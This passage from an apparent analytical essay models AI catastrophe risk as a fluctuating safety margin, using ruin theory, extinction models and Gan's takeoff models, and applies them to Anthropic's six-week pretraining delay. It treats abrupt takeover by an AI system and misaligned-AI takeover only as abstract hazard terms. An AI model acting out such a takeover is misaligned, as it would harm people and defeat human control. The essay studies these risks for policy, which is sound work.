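$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\sigma}},$$

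where $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage and $\sigma$ here stands for technological uncertainty. With an advantage of 1, raising the uncertainty from 0.5 to 2 increases the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats uncertainty as given, but a laggard who could increase it, say by trying an untested training method, would have a reason to do so.

The laggard's interest can then conflict with everyone else's. Volatility improves the laggard's position in the race, but the world's safety margin has positive drift, so higher volatility in that margin makes catastrophe more likely. In the running example, if the laggard's attempt to catch up raises the margin's volatility by 10 percent, from 0.2 to 0.22, the chance of catastrophe rises from 37 to 44 percent.

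Fear of the catastrophe may not restrain the competitors. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human cognitive work. A catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally, so this harm cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second. The competitors may then deploy even when the expected result is negative, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of such cases. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm to others, or sharing the winner's prize so that competitors lose less by coming second.

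The cancellation holds only if waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely for the player who waits. It would fail if one side's restraint gave both sides time to make their systems safer. Tan cites a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the decision to start a race, while Tan's covers a race already under way.

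Even for humanity as a whole, the chance of reaching safety is not all that matters. In the world with a drift of −0.02 and an upper boundary at 2, raising the volatility from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the odds but shortens the average time to either outcome from 23 years to 6. People alive today may reasonably want those years. There may also be a third option, which is to stop the process. *Control and stopping of a diffusion process on an interval* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 1999) studies a controller who can do this and collect a reward that depends on the process's position. If only full safety earns the highest reward, the best policy at any lower position is either to maximise $\mu/\sigma^2$ or to stop. If people could freeze the world permanently at a margin of 1, and thought this 60 percent as good as full safety, stopping would be better than a gamble with a 44 percent chance of success.

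The case for gambling also needs evidence that the drift is negative, but nobody has measured even its sign. Gan cites leading AI researchers who warn that safety research is lagging, and Amodei's argument that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Both could be true, since safety research can become more productive and still lag.

Suppose an analyst believes the drift is either 0.02 or −0.02, and is considering raising volatility from 0.1 to 0.2 to improve the chance of surviving a century. The increase adds 4 percentage points to that chance if the drift is negative and subtracts 30 if it is positive, so the analyst would have to be at least 88 percent sure that the drift was negative for the increase to make sense. The required confidence depends on what counts as success. If success means reaching an upper boundary at 2, raising volatility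 from 0.2 to 0.4 makes sense if the drift is more likely to be negative than positive. If the boundary is at 5, the analyst needs to be 76 percent sure that the drift is negative.

A gambler can get round this problem. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) shows that some strategies are nearly optimal whatever the chance of winning each bet. This is possible partly because a gambler can learn the odds from thousands of tiny bets at almost no cost. AI policymakers can't run such trials, and in the running example even a century of exact measurements would leave a standard error of 0.02 in the estimated drift, as large as the drift itself.

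## Adding sudden shocks and unstable volatility

The policies compared so far all act on a margin that moves continuously, so a world far from zero today can't fail tomorrow. Real margins may drop suddenly, and some catastrophes may bypass the margin. Volatility may change over time, and bad years may come in runs. Models with these features can have the same drift and average volatility as the running example but a very different chance of catastrophe.

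### A hazard that no margin stops

Suppose that catastrophe can also strike at a constant rate $h$, whatever the margin, as an abrupt takeover by an AI system might. A world survives to year $t$ only if it escapes both dangers. If they are independent, the chances of escaping them multiply:

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,S_{\text{margin}}(t).$$

This is the simplest *jump-diffusion*, a model that combines continuous movement with sudden jumps. With $h$ at 0.1 percent a year, the running example changes as follows:

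| Years from now | Survival, margin alone | Survival with the extra hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

The extra hazard matters little at first because the margin is the greater danger for most of the first century. Shortly before year 100, the margin's own hazard falls below 0.1 percent a year, and from then on the sudden event is the main threat. Because $h$ never falls, no world survives forever. If $h$ dropped to zero after a century, 57 percent of worlds would survive forever.

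The formula for perils that end at random also applies here, with $h$ in place of $\lambda$. It shows that the margin runs out first in 35 percent of worlds and the sudden event comes first in the other 65 percent. The average world lasts about 650 years.

The extra hazard greatly weakens the moving-margin version of the time of perils argument. Adding 0.1 to the margin was worth about 35,000 years when the future could last a million years, but with the extra hazard it is worth about 35 years. A defender of the argument therefore has to show both that the margin will grow and that sudden dangers will fade. A state hazard, for instance, lasts as long as the dangerous system stays in use.

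Making the margin perfectly safe would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 23 to 37 percent, and halving the jump rate $h$ instead would raise it to 38 percent. The two-for-one exchange rate between volatility and drift therefore applies only to risk that passes through the margin. As in Nagaraj and Lee's model, reducing the diffusing part of the risk does not reduce the risk of an independent, irreversible jump.

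### Losses that a margin can absorb

Many shocks are fatal only if the margin is already small. The *Cramér–Lundberg model*, the standard insurance model, describes such shocks. An insurer starts with a reserve $x$ and earns a steady income of $c$ a year. Losses arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, with an average size of $m$. The reserve's drift is therefore $c - \lambda m$ a year, which we assume is positive.

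A fair game again gives the chance of ruin. Let $X$ be the reserve and $Y$ the size of a loss. Over a short time $dt$, income multiplies $e^{-RX}$ by $e^{-Rc\,dt}$, and with probability $\lambda\,dt$ a loss multiplies it by $e^{RY}$. The average stays constant if

$$\lambda\left(E[e^{RY}] - 1\right) = cR,$$

where $E$ denotes an average. The positive solution $R$ is the adjustment coefficient. As *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* points out, ruin can happen only when a loss arrives, and that loss may take the reserve past zero. At ruin $e^{-RX}$ is therefore at least 1, so the chance of ruin cannot exceed the game's starting value:

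$$P \le e^{-Rx}.$$

This is *Lundberg's inequality*. For exponentially distributed losses, *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives $R = (c-\lambda m)/(mc)$. In the earlier example of an insurer with one loss a year, $R$ is 0.88. Starting from a margin of 1, the bound on the chance of ruin is 42 percent, while the exact chance is 36.5 percent.

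#### Recovering the diffusion

Expanding $e^{RY}$ as a series and dividing by $R$ turns the equation into

$$c - \lambda m = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda E[Y^2]\,R + \tfrac{1}{6}\lambda E[Y^3]\,R^2 + \dots$$

The left side is the drift $\mu$, and $\lambda E[Y^2]$ is the variance per year, $\sigma^2$. If losses become smaller and more frequent while the drift and variance stay fixed, every right-hand term after the first shrinks to zero. The equation then gives $R = 2\mu/\sigma^2$, the coefficient for a diffusion.

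The omitted terms are all positive, so the true $R$ is smaller than the diffusion's, and the diffusion therefore understates the risk to a well-protected world. Cohen and Young prove a bound on the diffusion's error that holds for every starting reserve, but the bound is absolute, so the error can still be large relative to a tiny probability. In the example, the exact probability from a margin of 10 is 0.014 percent, three times the diffusion's figure.

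The omitted terms matter less when $R$ is small, as it is when drift is weak. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about wildlife. A diffusion describes ordinary fluctuations well but has to extrapolate from them to the large ones that cause extinction, which generally fails unless the population's growth rate is close to zero.

#### Adding losses to a diffusion

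A margin can also fluctuate continuously and suffer sudden losses. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) gives the equation for this case:

$$\lambda\left(E[e^{RY}] - 1\right) = cR - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2R^2.$$

Suppose the running example also has a shock about once a century, of exponentially distributed size with mean 0.5. The adjustment coefficient falls from 1 to 0.63. The chance of catastrophe rises from 37 to 50 percent for a margin of 1, and from 0.7 to 3.9 percent for a margin of 5. A larger margin still protects well against these shocks, though not at all against $h$.

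Shocks are more dangerous if they arrive together. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) studies an insurer whose losses follow a clock that runs at a random speed. The result is another Cramér–Lundberg model with its own adjustment coefficient. For example, if the insurer with one loss a year instead suffered two such losses at once every two years on average, $R$ would fall from 0.88 to 0.59, and the bound on the probability of ruin from a margin of 5 would rise from 1.3 to 5.2 percent. A fault in an AI model that many hospitals and banks share could cause losses to arrive together in this way.

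### Are sudden losses worse than steady fluctuations?

Ecologists have studied this question for decades. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) models a population that grows exponentially up to a ceiling $K$. In one version the growth rate fluctuates continuously, and in another, random catastrophes each remove a fixed share of the population. The ceiling makes extinction certain, so Lande calculates the average time to extinction.

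If long-run growth is positive, the average time to extinction rises as a power of $K$, whether the population faces continuous fluctuations or catastrophes. In each case, the exponent is the adjustment coefficient for the logarithm of the population. For continuous fluctuations it is $2\mu/\sigma^2$, and for catastrophes it solves the Cramér–Lundberg equation with losses of a fixed size. In one of Lande's examples, each catastrophe leaves 13.5 percent of the population alive, but average survival time still rises faster than in proportion to $K$ if the annual growth rate is at least 6.4 times the number of catastrophes per year.

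Lande concluded that neither kind of fluctuation is more dangerous in general, because their relative danger depends on the size and frequency of the catastrophes and on the variance of growth. Schlomann (2017), in *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth*, compared them by gradually turning one model into the other. He made rare, large catastrophes smaller and more frequent, while adjusting the growth rate and carrying capacity to keep the population's average size, ignoring extinction, the same. This raised the average time to extinction by orders of magnitude.

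These results are compatible because Lande did not match the two kinds of fluctuation in this way. Schlomann's comparison suggests that a diffusion model fitted to a world with rare, large setbacks will probably give estimates that are too optimistic.

It is also unclear whether catastrophes are a separate process from ordinary fluctuations. *Stochastic extinction* (Tremblay, 2026) treats environmental catastrophes as the rare extremes of those fluctuations. If AI catastrophes are similar, a record of smaller incidents gives some indication of how often catastrophes occur, but it may give none if they come from an independent hazard.

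### Heavy tails

Lundberg's inequality requires very large losses to be extremely rare. A loss distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of a loss exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. In that case $E[e^{RY}]$ is infinite for every positive $R$, so there is no adjustment coefficient and the exponential bound fails.

Most common heavy-tailed distributions are *subexponential*. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) defines this by comparing two independent losses with one. For very large amounts, the chance that the two add up to more than the amount is about twice the chance that one loss exceeds it. So when the total is enormous, a single loss is almost always responsible. The chance of ruin from a large reserve is then approximately

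$$P \approx \frac{\lambda}{c-\lambda m}\int_x^\infty P(Y>y)\,dy.$$

A large reserve grows at roughly its average rate until one loss wipes it out. After $t$ years it is about $x + \mu t$, and losses bigger than that arrive at a rate of $\lambda P(Y > x + \mu t)$. Adding up this rate over all future dates gives the formula.

To see how much the tail matters, compare two worlds with the same steady income, the same average loss per year (0.14) and the drift and volatility of the running example. The thin-tailed world suffers one loss a year on average, with an exponentially distributed size. The heavy-tailed world suffers two a year that are half as large on average. Their sizes follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $y$ is $(1+y/0.14)^{-3}$. The chances of ruin are:

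| Starting margin | Diffusion | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 370 |
| 20 | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 46 million | 1 in 2,200 |

At a margin of 1, the heavy-tailed world is slightly safer than the others. Much of its variance comes from very rare, very large losses, so its ordinary years vary less. At a margin of 20, it is about 20,000 times as dangerous as the thin-tailed world. Doubling the margin from 10 to 20 divides the risk by about 6,400 if the tail is thin but only by 6 if it is heavy. At larger margins, each doubling divides the heavy-tailed risk by about 4.

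Heavy-tailed losses also change the timing. A diffusion that starts at 20 has practically no chance of reaching zero in the first century. With heavy-tailed losses, about a sixth of the total probability of reaching zero falls in that century, because a fatal loss can come at any time and the margin grows by only a tenth over the period. This estimate uses the single-loss formula with the sum stopped at year 100. *On subexponential tails for the maxima* (2016) proves an estimate for heavy-tailed losses that holds uniformly over all time horizons.

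With heavy tails, limiting the largest possible loss can be much more effective than building up the margin. If no single loss in the heavy-tailed world could exceed 1, the chance of ruin from a margin of 10 would fall from 1 in 370 to below 1 in 100,000. For AI, this favours limits on how much damage any one system could do, provided those limits hold in the worst cases. The hazard $h$ is the extreme case of a heavy tail, since it is equivalent to a loss larger than any margin.

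### Beyond the variance

The two worlds with different tails have the same drift and volatility, so those two numbers alone can't determine the risk. *Extinction in a branching process* (Sawaya and Klaere, 2013) shows more generally how the *moments* of a distribution affect extinction. The first moment of a random number $X$ is its average, the second is the average of $X^2$, the third is the average of $X^3$, and so on.

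In a *branching process*, each individual leaves a random number of offspring and then dies. Let $q$ be the chance that one individual's line eventually dies out. If the individual has $X$ offspring, all $X$ of their lines must die out too, which has a probability of $q^X$. Averaging over the possible numbers of offspring gives

$$q = E[q^X] = 1 + m_1\ln q + \frac{m_2(\ln q)^2}{2} + \frac{m_3(\ln q)^3}{6} + \dots$$

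where $m_k$ is the $k$th moment. Since $q$ is below 1, its logarithm is negative. Odd powers of the logarithm are therefore negative and even powers are positive. Larger odd moments favour survival, and larger even moments favour extinction.

Sawaya and Klaere compare two reproductive strategies that both average two offspring, with a maximum of 20. The first line has an 18 percent probability of dying out, and the second has a 50 percent probability. Most of this gap probably comes from the variance, which is about 1.8 for the first strategy and 6 for the second. The example therefore shows that the average alone doesn't determine the extinction probability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the third moment.

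They also calculate how tightly the first few moments constrain the extinction probability. For the safer strategy, the average and the maximum alone allow any probability from 0 to 92 percent. Adding the second moment narrows the range to 0–33 percent, and knowing four moments narrows it to 8–21 percent.

The same alternation applies to changes in a safety margin. Suppose one margin gains 0.087 in nine years out of ten, on average, and loses 0.58 in the other year. A second margin loses 0.047 in nine years out of ten, on average, and gains 0.62 in the other. Both have the drift and volatility of the running example, but their adjustment coefficients are 0.86 and 1.24. Starting from a margin of 5, the exponential bounds on the chance of catastrophe are 1.4 and 0.2 percent, respectively. The first margin looks safer in most years because it usually grows, but its rare losses make it more dangerous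 than the second.

### Volatility that changes

Volatility can be random, as in financial markets, which have calm and turbulent periods. Masoliver and Perelló (2009), in *First-passage and risk evaluation under stochastic volatility*, study the *Heston model*, in which the variance of a share's returns fluctuates around a normal level. They remove the drift and calculate the chance that the total return reaches a given level within a given time.

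If the variance stays close to its normal value, the chance of hitting a level falls extremely fast with distance, almost as it does under constant volatility. If the variance fluctuates strongly, the chance falls only in inverse proportion to distance, so doubling a large distance halves the risk. For nearby levels, strong fluctuations instead make a hit less likely. Masoliver and Perelló consider this reversal unimportant for controlling financial risk because it affects only small losses. It could matter more for a safety margin, since nobody knows how far away the boundary is.

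A simple version of the running example shows both effects. Suppose the variance is permanently either 0.01 or 0.07 a year, with equal probability, so that it still averages 0.04. The chance of ever reaching zero from a margin of 1 falls from 37 to 29 percent. From a margin of 5, it rises from 0.7 to 2.9 percent, and almost all of that chance comes from the high-variance case.

The effect depends on how long volatility stays high or low. If it switched every few months, the differences would average out and the risk would return to about 37 percent. Masoliver and Perelló likewise find that over long enough periods the Heston model behaves as if its volatility were constant. Using the average volatility is therefore most likely to misstate the risk when periods of high or low volatility last for decades.

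### Runs of bad years

The running example also assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last. But bad years may cluster, for instance because the same political conflict delays several safety measures. Ecologists call positively correlated fluctuations *red noise* and independent ones *white noise*. Red noise seems more dangerous because a population has less time to recover between bad years.

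The evidence is much less clear. Ripa and Lundberg (1996), in *Noise colour and the risk of population extinctions*, found that stronger positive correlation clearly lowered the risk of extinction in their models. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites their paper for the opposite conclusion. Lande's models assume no correlation between years, so they don't address the question. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that theoretical studies disagree even about whether correlation raises or lowers the risk.

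Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers match red noise to white noise. Heino, Ripa and Kaitala (2000), in *Extinction risk under coloured environmental noise*, point out that red noise varies little over short periods and much more over long ones, so its variance can match that of white noise over only one chosen length of time. In one example, both kinds receive random shocks with a standard deviation of 12. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.95, the red series eventually has a standard deviation of 38.

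Heino and colleagues then simulated a population whose food supply or habitat fluctuated in these ways. When they kept the yearly shocks the same size, strong correlation raised the risk of extinction. When they shrank the shocks to keep the long-run variance the same, correlation often lowered it. *Does red noise increase or decrease extinction risk?* (2006) attributes the conflicting results to two opposing features of red noise, its runs of poor years and its effect on single extreme events.

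The effect of red noise also depends on how a population returns to its usual size. According to *Timescale analyses of fluctuations in coexisting populations*, many studies find that red noise endangers populations that return smoothly, while those that overshoot are more at risk from fluctuations that tend to alternate. A safety margin with constant drift has no usual size to return to. The closest case is a population whose growth averages zero and doesn't depend on its size. Heino and colleagues cite Foley (1994) as finding that red noise is more dangerous than white noise for such a population.

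*The effect of autocorrelation in environmental variability on the persistence of populations* (2004) reports that experimental populations died out sooner as the autocorrelation in their environment increased, but that introducing the founding members one after another instead of all at once could fully offset this effect.

In the running example, suppose each year's surprise has a spread of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the previous year's. Over long periods, the variance is then three times what it would be if the years were independent, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 37 percent to 72 percent in the hitting-probability formula. The 72 percent is somewhat too high, because the formula leaves out how far below zero the margin falls in the year it crosses. If the analyst had instead estimated the 0.2 from changes over several decades, it would already include the correlation,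 and the chance would stay close to 37 percent. Estimating volatility from yearly changes can therefore seriously understate the risk.

Very long bad spells can make a larger safety margin almost useless. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that if environmental noise stays correlated for long enough, a population's risk of extinction no longer depends on its carrying capacity. A safety margin with a ceiling could behave the same way. If a bad spell reduces the margin by 0.1 a year, a margin of 1 lasts 10 years and a margin of 5 lasts 50, so a century-long spell would destroy a world with either margin.

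## Judging proposals to slow or speed AI development

Drift and volatility have so far been rates per calendar year. A law that slowed AI development would probably change both, because fewer new systems would bring fewer setbacks each year but perhaps fewer advances in safety too. Whether the law would make the world safer depends on whether setbacks, safety advances or both would slow along with development.

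### Changing the clock

Let $c$ be the pace of development, so that at $c = 0.5$ it takes two calendar years to make one year's progress at today's pace. Suppose first that everything that moves the margin depends on development. The slower world's margin in year $t$ is then the margin that the original world would have had in year $ct$:

$$X_c(t) = X(ct).$$

This margin has a drift of $c\mu$ and a variance of $c\sigma^2$ per calendar year. It passes through the same values in the same order as the original, so it reaches zero if and only if the original does, and the date moves from $T$ to $T/c$. The hitting formula gives the same answer, because $c$ cancels:

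$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{2(c\mu)x}{c\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}.$$

In the running example, the chance that catastrophe ever happens is 37 percent at any pace of development. Halving the pace lowers the chance of catastrophe in the first century from 32 to 26 percent, and doubling it raises that chance to 35 percent.

The result holds even if governments vary the pace of development, including in response to the margin, as long as development never stops for good. The model makes the strong assumption that the margin changes only through development, so a permanent stop would leave the margin where it was and make the world perfectly safe.

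Slowing down can also help if something unrelated to development might end the danger. Suppose a treaty that would end it has the same chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of 50 years. For a margin with no drift, halving the pace of development lowers the chance of catastrophe from 37 to 24 percent, because the world goes through half as much dangerous development, on average, before the treaty. But if the danger ends only when AI can guard against other threats, slowing development delays that protection as much as it delays the danger, and the chance stays at 37 percent.

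### Two clocks

Real margins probably respond to both clocks. In one version of the running example, institutions and researchers add 0.03 a year to the margin whatever the pace, while development takes away $0.01c$ and causes all the shocks. In another, progress itself brings the safety gains, but the shocks, such as wars and pandemics, keep to the calendar. Both match the running example at today's pace:

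| Pace $c$ | Safety gains on calendar time (drift $0.03 - 0.01c$, variance $0.04c$) | Shocks on calendar time (drift $0.02c$, variance 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 61% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 78% | 14% |

A permanent halt is perfectly safe in the first version but makes catastrophe certain in the second. Tripling the pace in the first version also makes catastrophe certain, because the drift falls to zero.

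A small slowdown lowers the risk if development accounts for a smaller share of the drift than of the variance. In the first version, development accounts for −50 percent of the drift and 100 percent of the variance. In the second, it accounts for all of the drift and none of the variance. AI systems that help with safety research raise development's share of the drift. If 0.02 of the 0.03 gain depended on the pace, development would account for half of the drift, and slowing down would help only if development also caused more than half of the variance. Nobody has measured either share, so we can't decide from the table whether to slow down.

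### State risk, step risk and the case for speed

The earlier division of danger into state and step hazard comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Let $F$ be the level of capability, $\dot F$ its growth per month, $a(F)$ the state hazard per month and $b(F)$ the step hazard per unit of capability. Leaving out safety research, Gan writes the cumulative hazard as a sum over capability levels:

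$$H = \int \frac{a(F)}{\dot F}\,dF + \int b(F)\,dF.$$

Doubling the speed halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Step hazard therefore behaves like a margin that moves only with development.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the first term to argue for faster technological progress. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster growth means less time at each level. A civilisation that spends 50 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year before reaching safety has a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Cutting that time to 25 years lowers the chance to 22 percent. If technology never reaches a safe level, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, so a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely.

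A permanent acceleration can make indefinite survival possible. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year divided by the level of technology. If technology grows as $1 + t/50$, the hazard is the second one in the earlier table of falling risks, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If growth accelerates to $(1 + t/50)^2$, the hazard is the third one in that table, and there is some chance that catastrophe never happens.

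The argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which more advanced technology is always more dangerous and safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard is $A_t(1+t)^{-2}$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology. If technology grows as the square root of $1+t$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite. This resembles the first version of the margin model, where safety also improves on a fixed schedule.

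Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model lets policy respond as technology grows. Society consumes a fraction $z$ of what its technology allows and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to $A^\alpha z^\beta$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $\beta$ is greater than both $\alpha$ and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, if technology grows 16-fold and society goes from consuming all it can to consuming an eighth, the hazard falls to a quarter of its old level and consumption still doubles. A richer society may choose to give up this much because it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose. Risk then rises at first and later falls. Thorstad's doubts about the economic argument for a time of perils concerned an earlier draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer model avoids them.

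An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is itself dangerous. A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), adds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high.

Slow government is one kind of policy failure. Suppose $z$ should fall as $A^{-0.75}$, so that the hazard falls as $A^{-0.5}$. If policy responds at once, the cumulative hazard is proportional to $1/g$, where $g$ is the growth rate of technology, so faster growth is always safer. With a 20-year lag, the cumulative hazard is proportional to $e^{30g}/g$, which is lowest when technology grows at 3.3 percent a year. Doubling that growth rate raises the cumulative hazard by 36 percent, and halving the rate raises the hazard by 21 percent. The 20-year lag is invented, but AI could change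 a great deal in much less time.

Speed itself is dangerous if problems that arrive close together interact. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration leaves step risk unchanged only if the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. In the running example, if doubling the pace doubled the drift but quadrupled the variance, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 37 to 61 percent.

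Stephen McAleese described an early version of this trade-off for AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also prolongs other dangers that superintelligence might remove. McAleese concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks. For example, if AI would bring a 10 percent risk today, each year of preparation lowers that risk by 2 percent of its current level, and other dangers add 0.1 percentage points a year, then delay helps for about 35 years, until the AI risk has fallen to 5 percent. The 2026 models address the same trade-off over months.

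### Gan's two models of takeoff

Both of Gan's models cover a *takeoff* that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1. A laboratory has computing power $C$, and it devotes a share $u$ to capability research and a share $s$ to safety research, which builds up a stock of knowledge $K$:

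$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{uC}, \qquad \dot K = m\,y(s), \qquad \lambda = \left[a(F) + b(F)\dot F\right]e^{-K}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard per month, and $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the takeoff because better AI speeds up research. The function $y(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}$ equals 1 when safety gets its usual 5 percent share of computing power. At that share, each month of research adds $m = 0.086$ to the stock and reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Putting all computing power into safety multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.7.

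All the inputs are judgments or assumptions rather than measurements. Five are judgments from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 40 percent chance under outside assessors, the three companies, and the year of acceptable delay. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that half of it goes to capability research, that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which AI crosses in only the last three months.

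Gan then fits the productivity of safety research to these inputs. He treats the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause at the start and finds the value of $m$ that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This fit is the weakest step, because the regime is not a pause and the results depend heavily on $m$. The 75 percent is also at the high end of estimates. Forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

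Gan's preferred policy is *learn-then-replay*. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late. The policy keeps the industry's hazard below Gan's ceiling of 0.049 a month if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times its fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that bound and 2 percent at the fitted value. The drawback is that customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30.

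*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines why companies would not slow down by themselves. Let $V$ be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A rule that binds every company and maximises their joint value slows development until $V$ falls to the discount rate $r$, which is 0.25 percent a month. A racing company stops slowing much sooner, at

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

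or 8.3 percent a month. With $N = 3$ companies, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The rest of the gap comes from the prize for market leadership, where $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing companies would take 18 months, so the model explains that speed but doesn't predict it.

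Under the common rule, takeoff takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent. If every company also raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance would be 4.1 percent. If only one company adopted the rule's pace, the chance would be 57 percent.

The two models share a calibration with *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, so their policies can go side by side:

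| Policy | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| More safety research, using customers' computing power | None | 51% |
| Slower research at every company, usual safety share | 12 months | 47% |
| Pause at the start, capability computing moved to safety | 12 months | 15% |
| Learn-then-replay, fitted productivity | 12 months | 2% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 51 months | 5.8% |

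Three of these policies each delay AI by one year, but they leave risks of 47, 15 and 2 percent. In Gan's models, how companies use the delay matters more than the delay itself. This result depends on early safety research still protecting much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless over the takeoff, the pause at the start would leave a risk of 31 percent instead of 15.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing AI development could raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that capping capability research at 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous system. An early pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This reduction would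 shrink, and could become an increase, if step hazard grew more than proportionally with speed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

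The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Gan's formula for a pause at the start of takeoff can be used to estimate how such delays change the chance of catastrophe. A pause of $\delta$ months multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-0.086\delta}$ and adds a hazard of about 0.002 a month while it lasts. If the whole industry lost two and a half days, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 74.8 percent. If every company stopped capability research for six weeks, it would fall to 71 percent, or to 66 percent if they also moved the computing power to safety work. Since only one of the three companies has delayed its training, the effect of the lost days is below a tenth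 of a percentage point.

The effect is even smaller in the margin model. If safety gains accrue with calendar time and add 0.03 a year to the margin, two and a half days add 0.0002, and the running example's chance of catastrophe falls from 36.79 to 36.78 percent.

But Anthropic delayed training to make the model safer rather than to gain a few days. In Gan's model, work that permanently removed 1 percent of the industry's later hazard would lower the risk by 0.35 points, more than an industry-wide delay of two or three days would. Neither model can show whether Anthropic's work will reduce the hazard that much. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the pause is just a natural gap between training runs, with the computing power going to later stages of training.

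Other measures would take longer to play out. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027. The last column applies Gan's formula as if the whole industry paused for the estimated delay at the start of takeoff:

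| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 74.8% |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 60–64% |
| 15 percent cap | About a year | 40% |

These figures probably make the waiting periods look better than they are, because the delay builds up during takeoff instead of coming before it. Gan studies a longer version, in which companies do research with older models, and finds that it adds time mainly near the end of takeoff, when the state hazard is highest. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect of a year's delay of this kind ranges from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. A pause that moves computing power to safety lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points.

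In a December 2 reply, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the delay. They run the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

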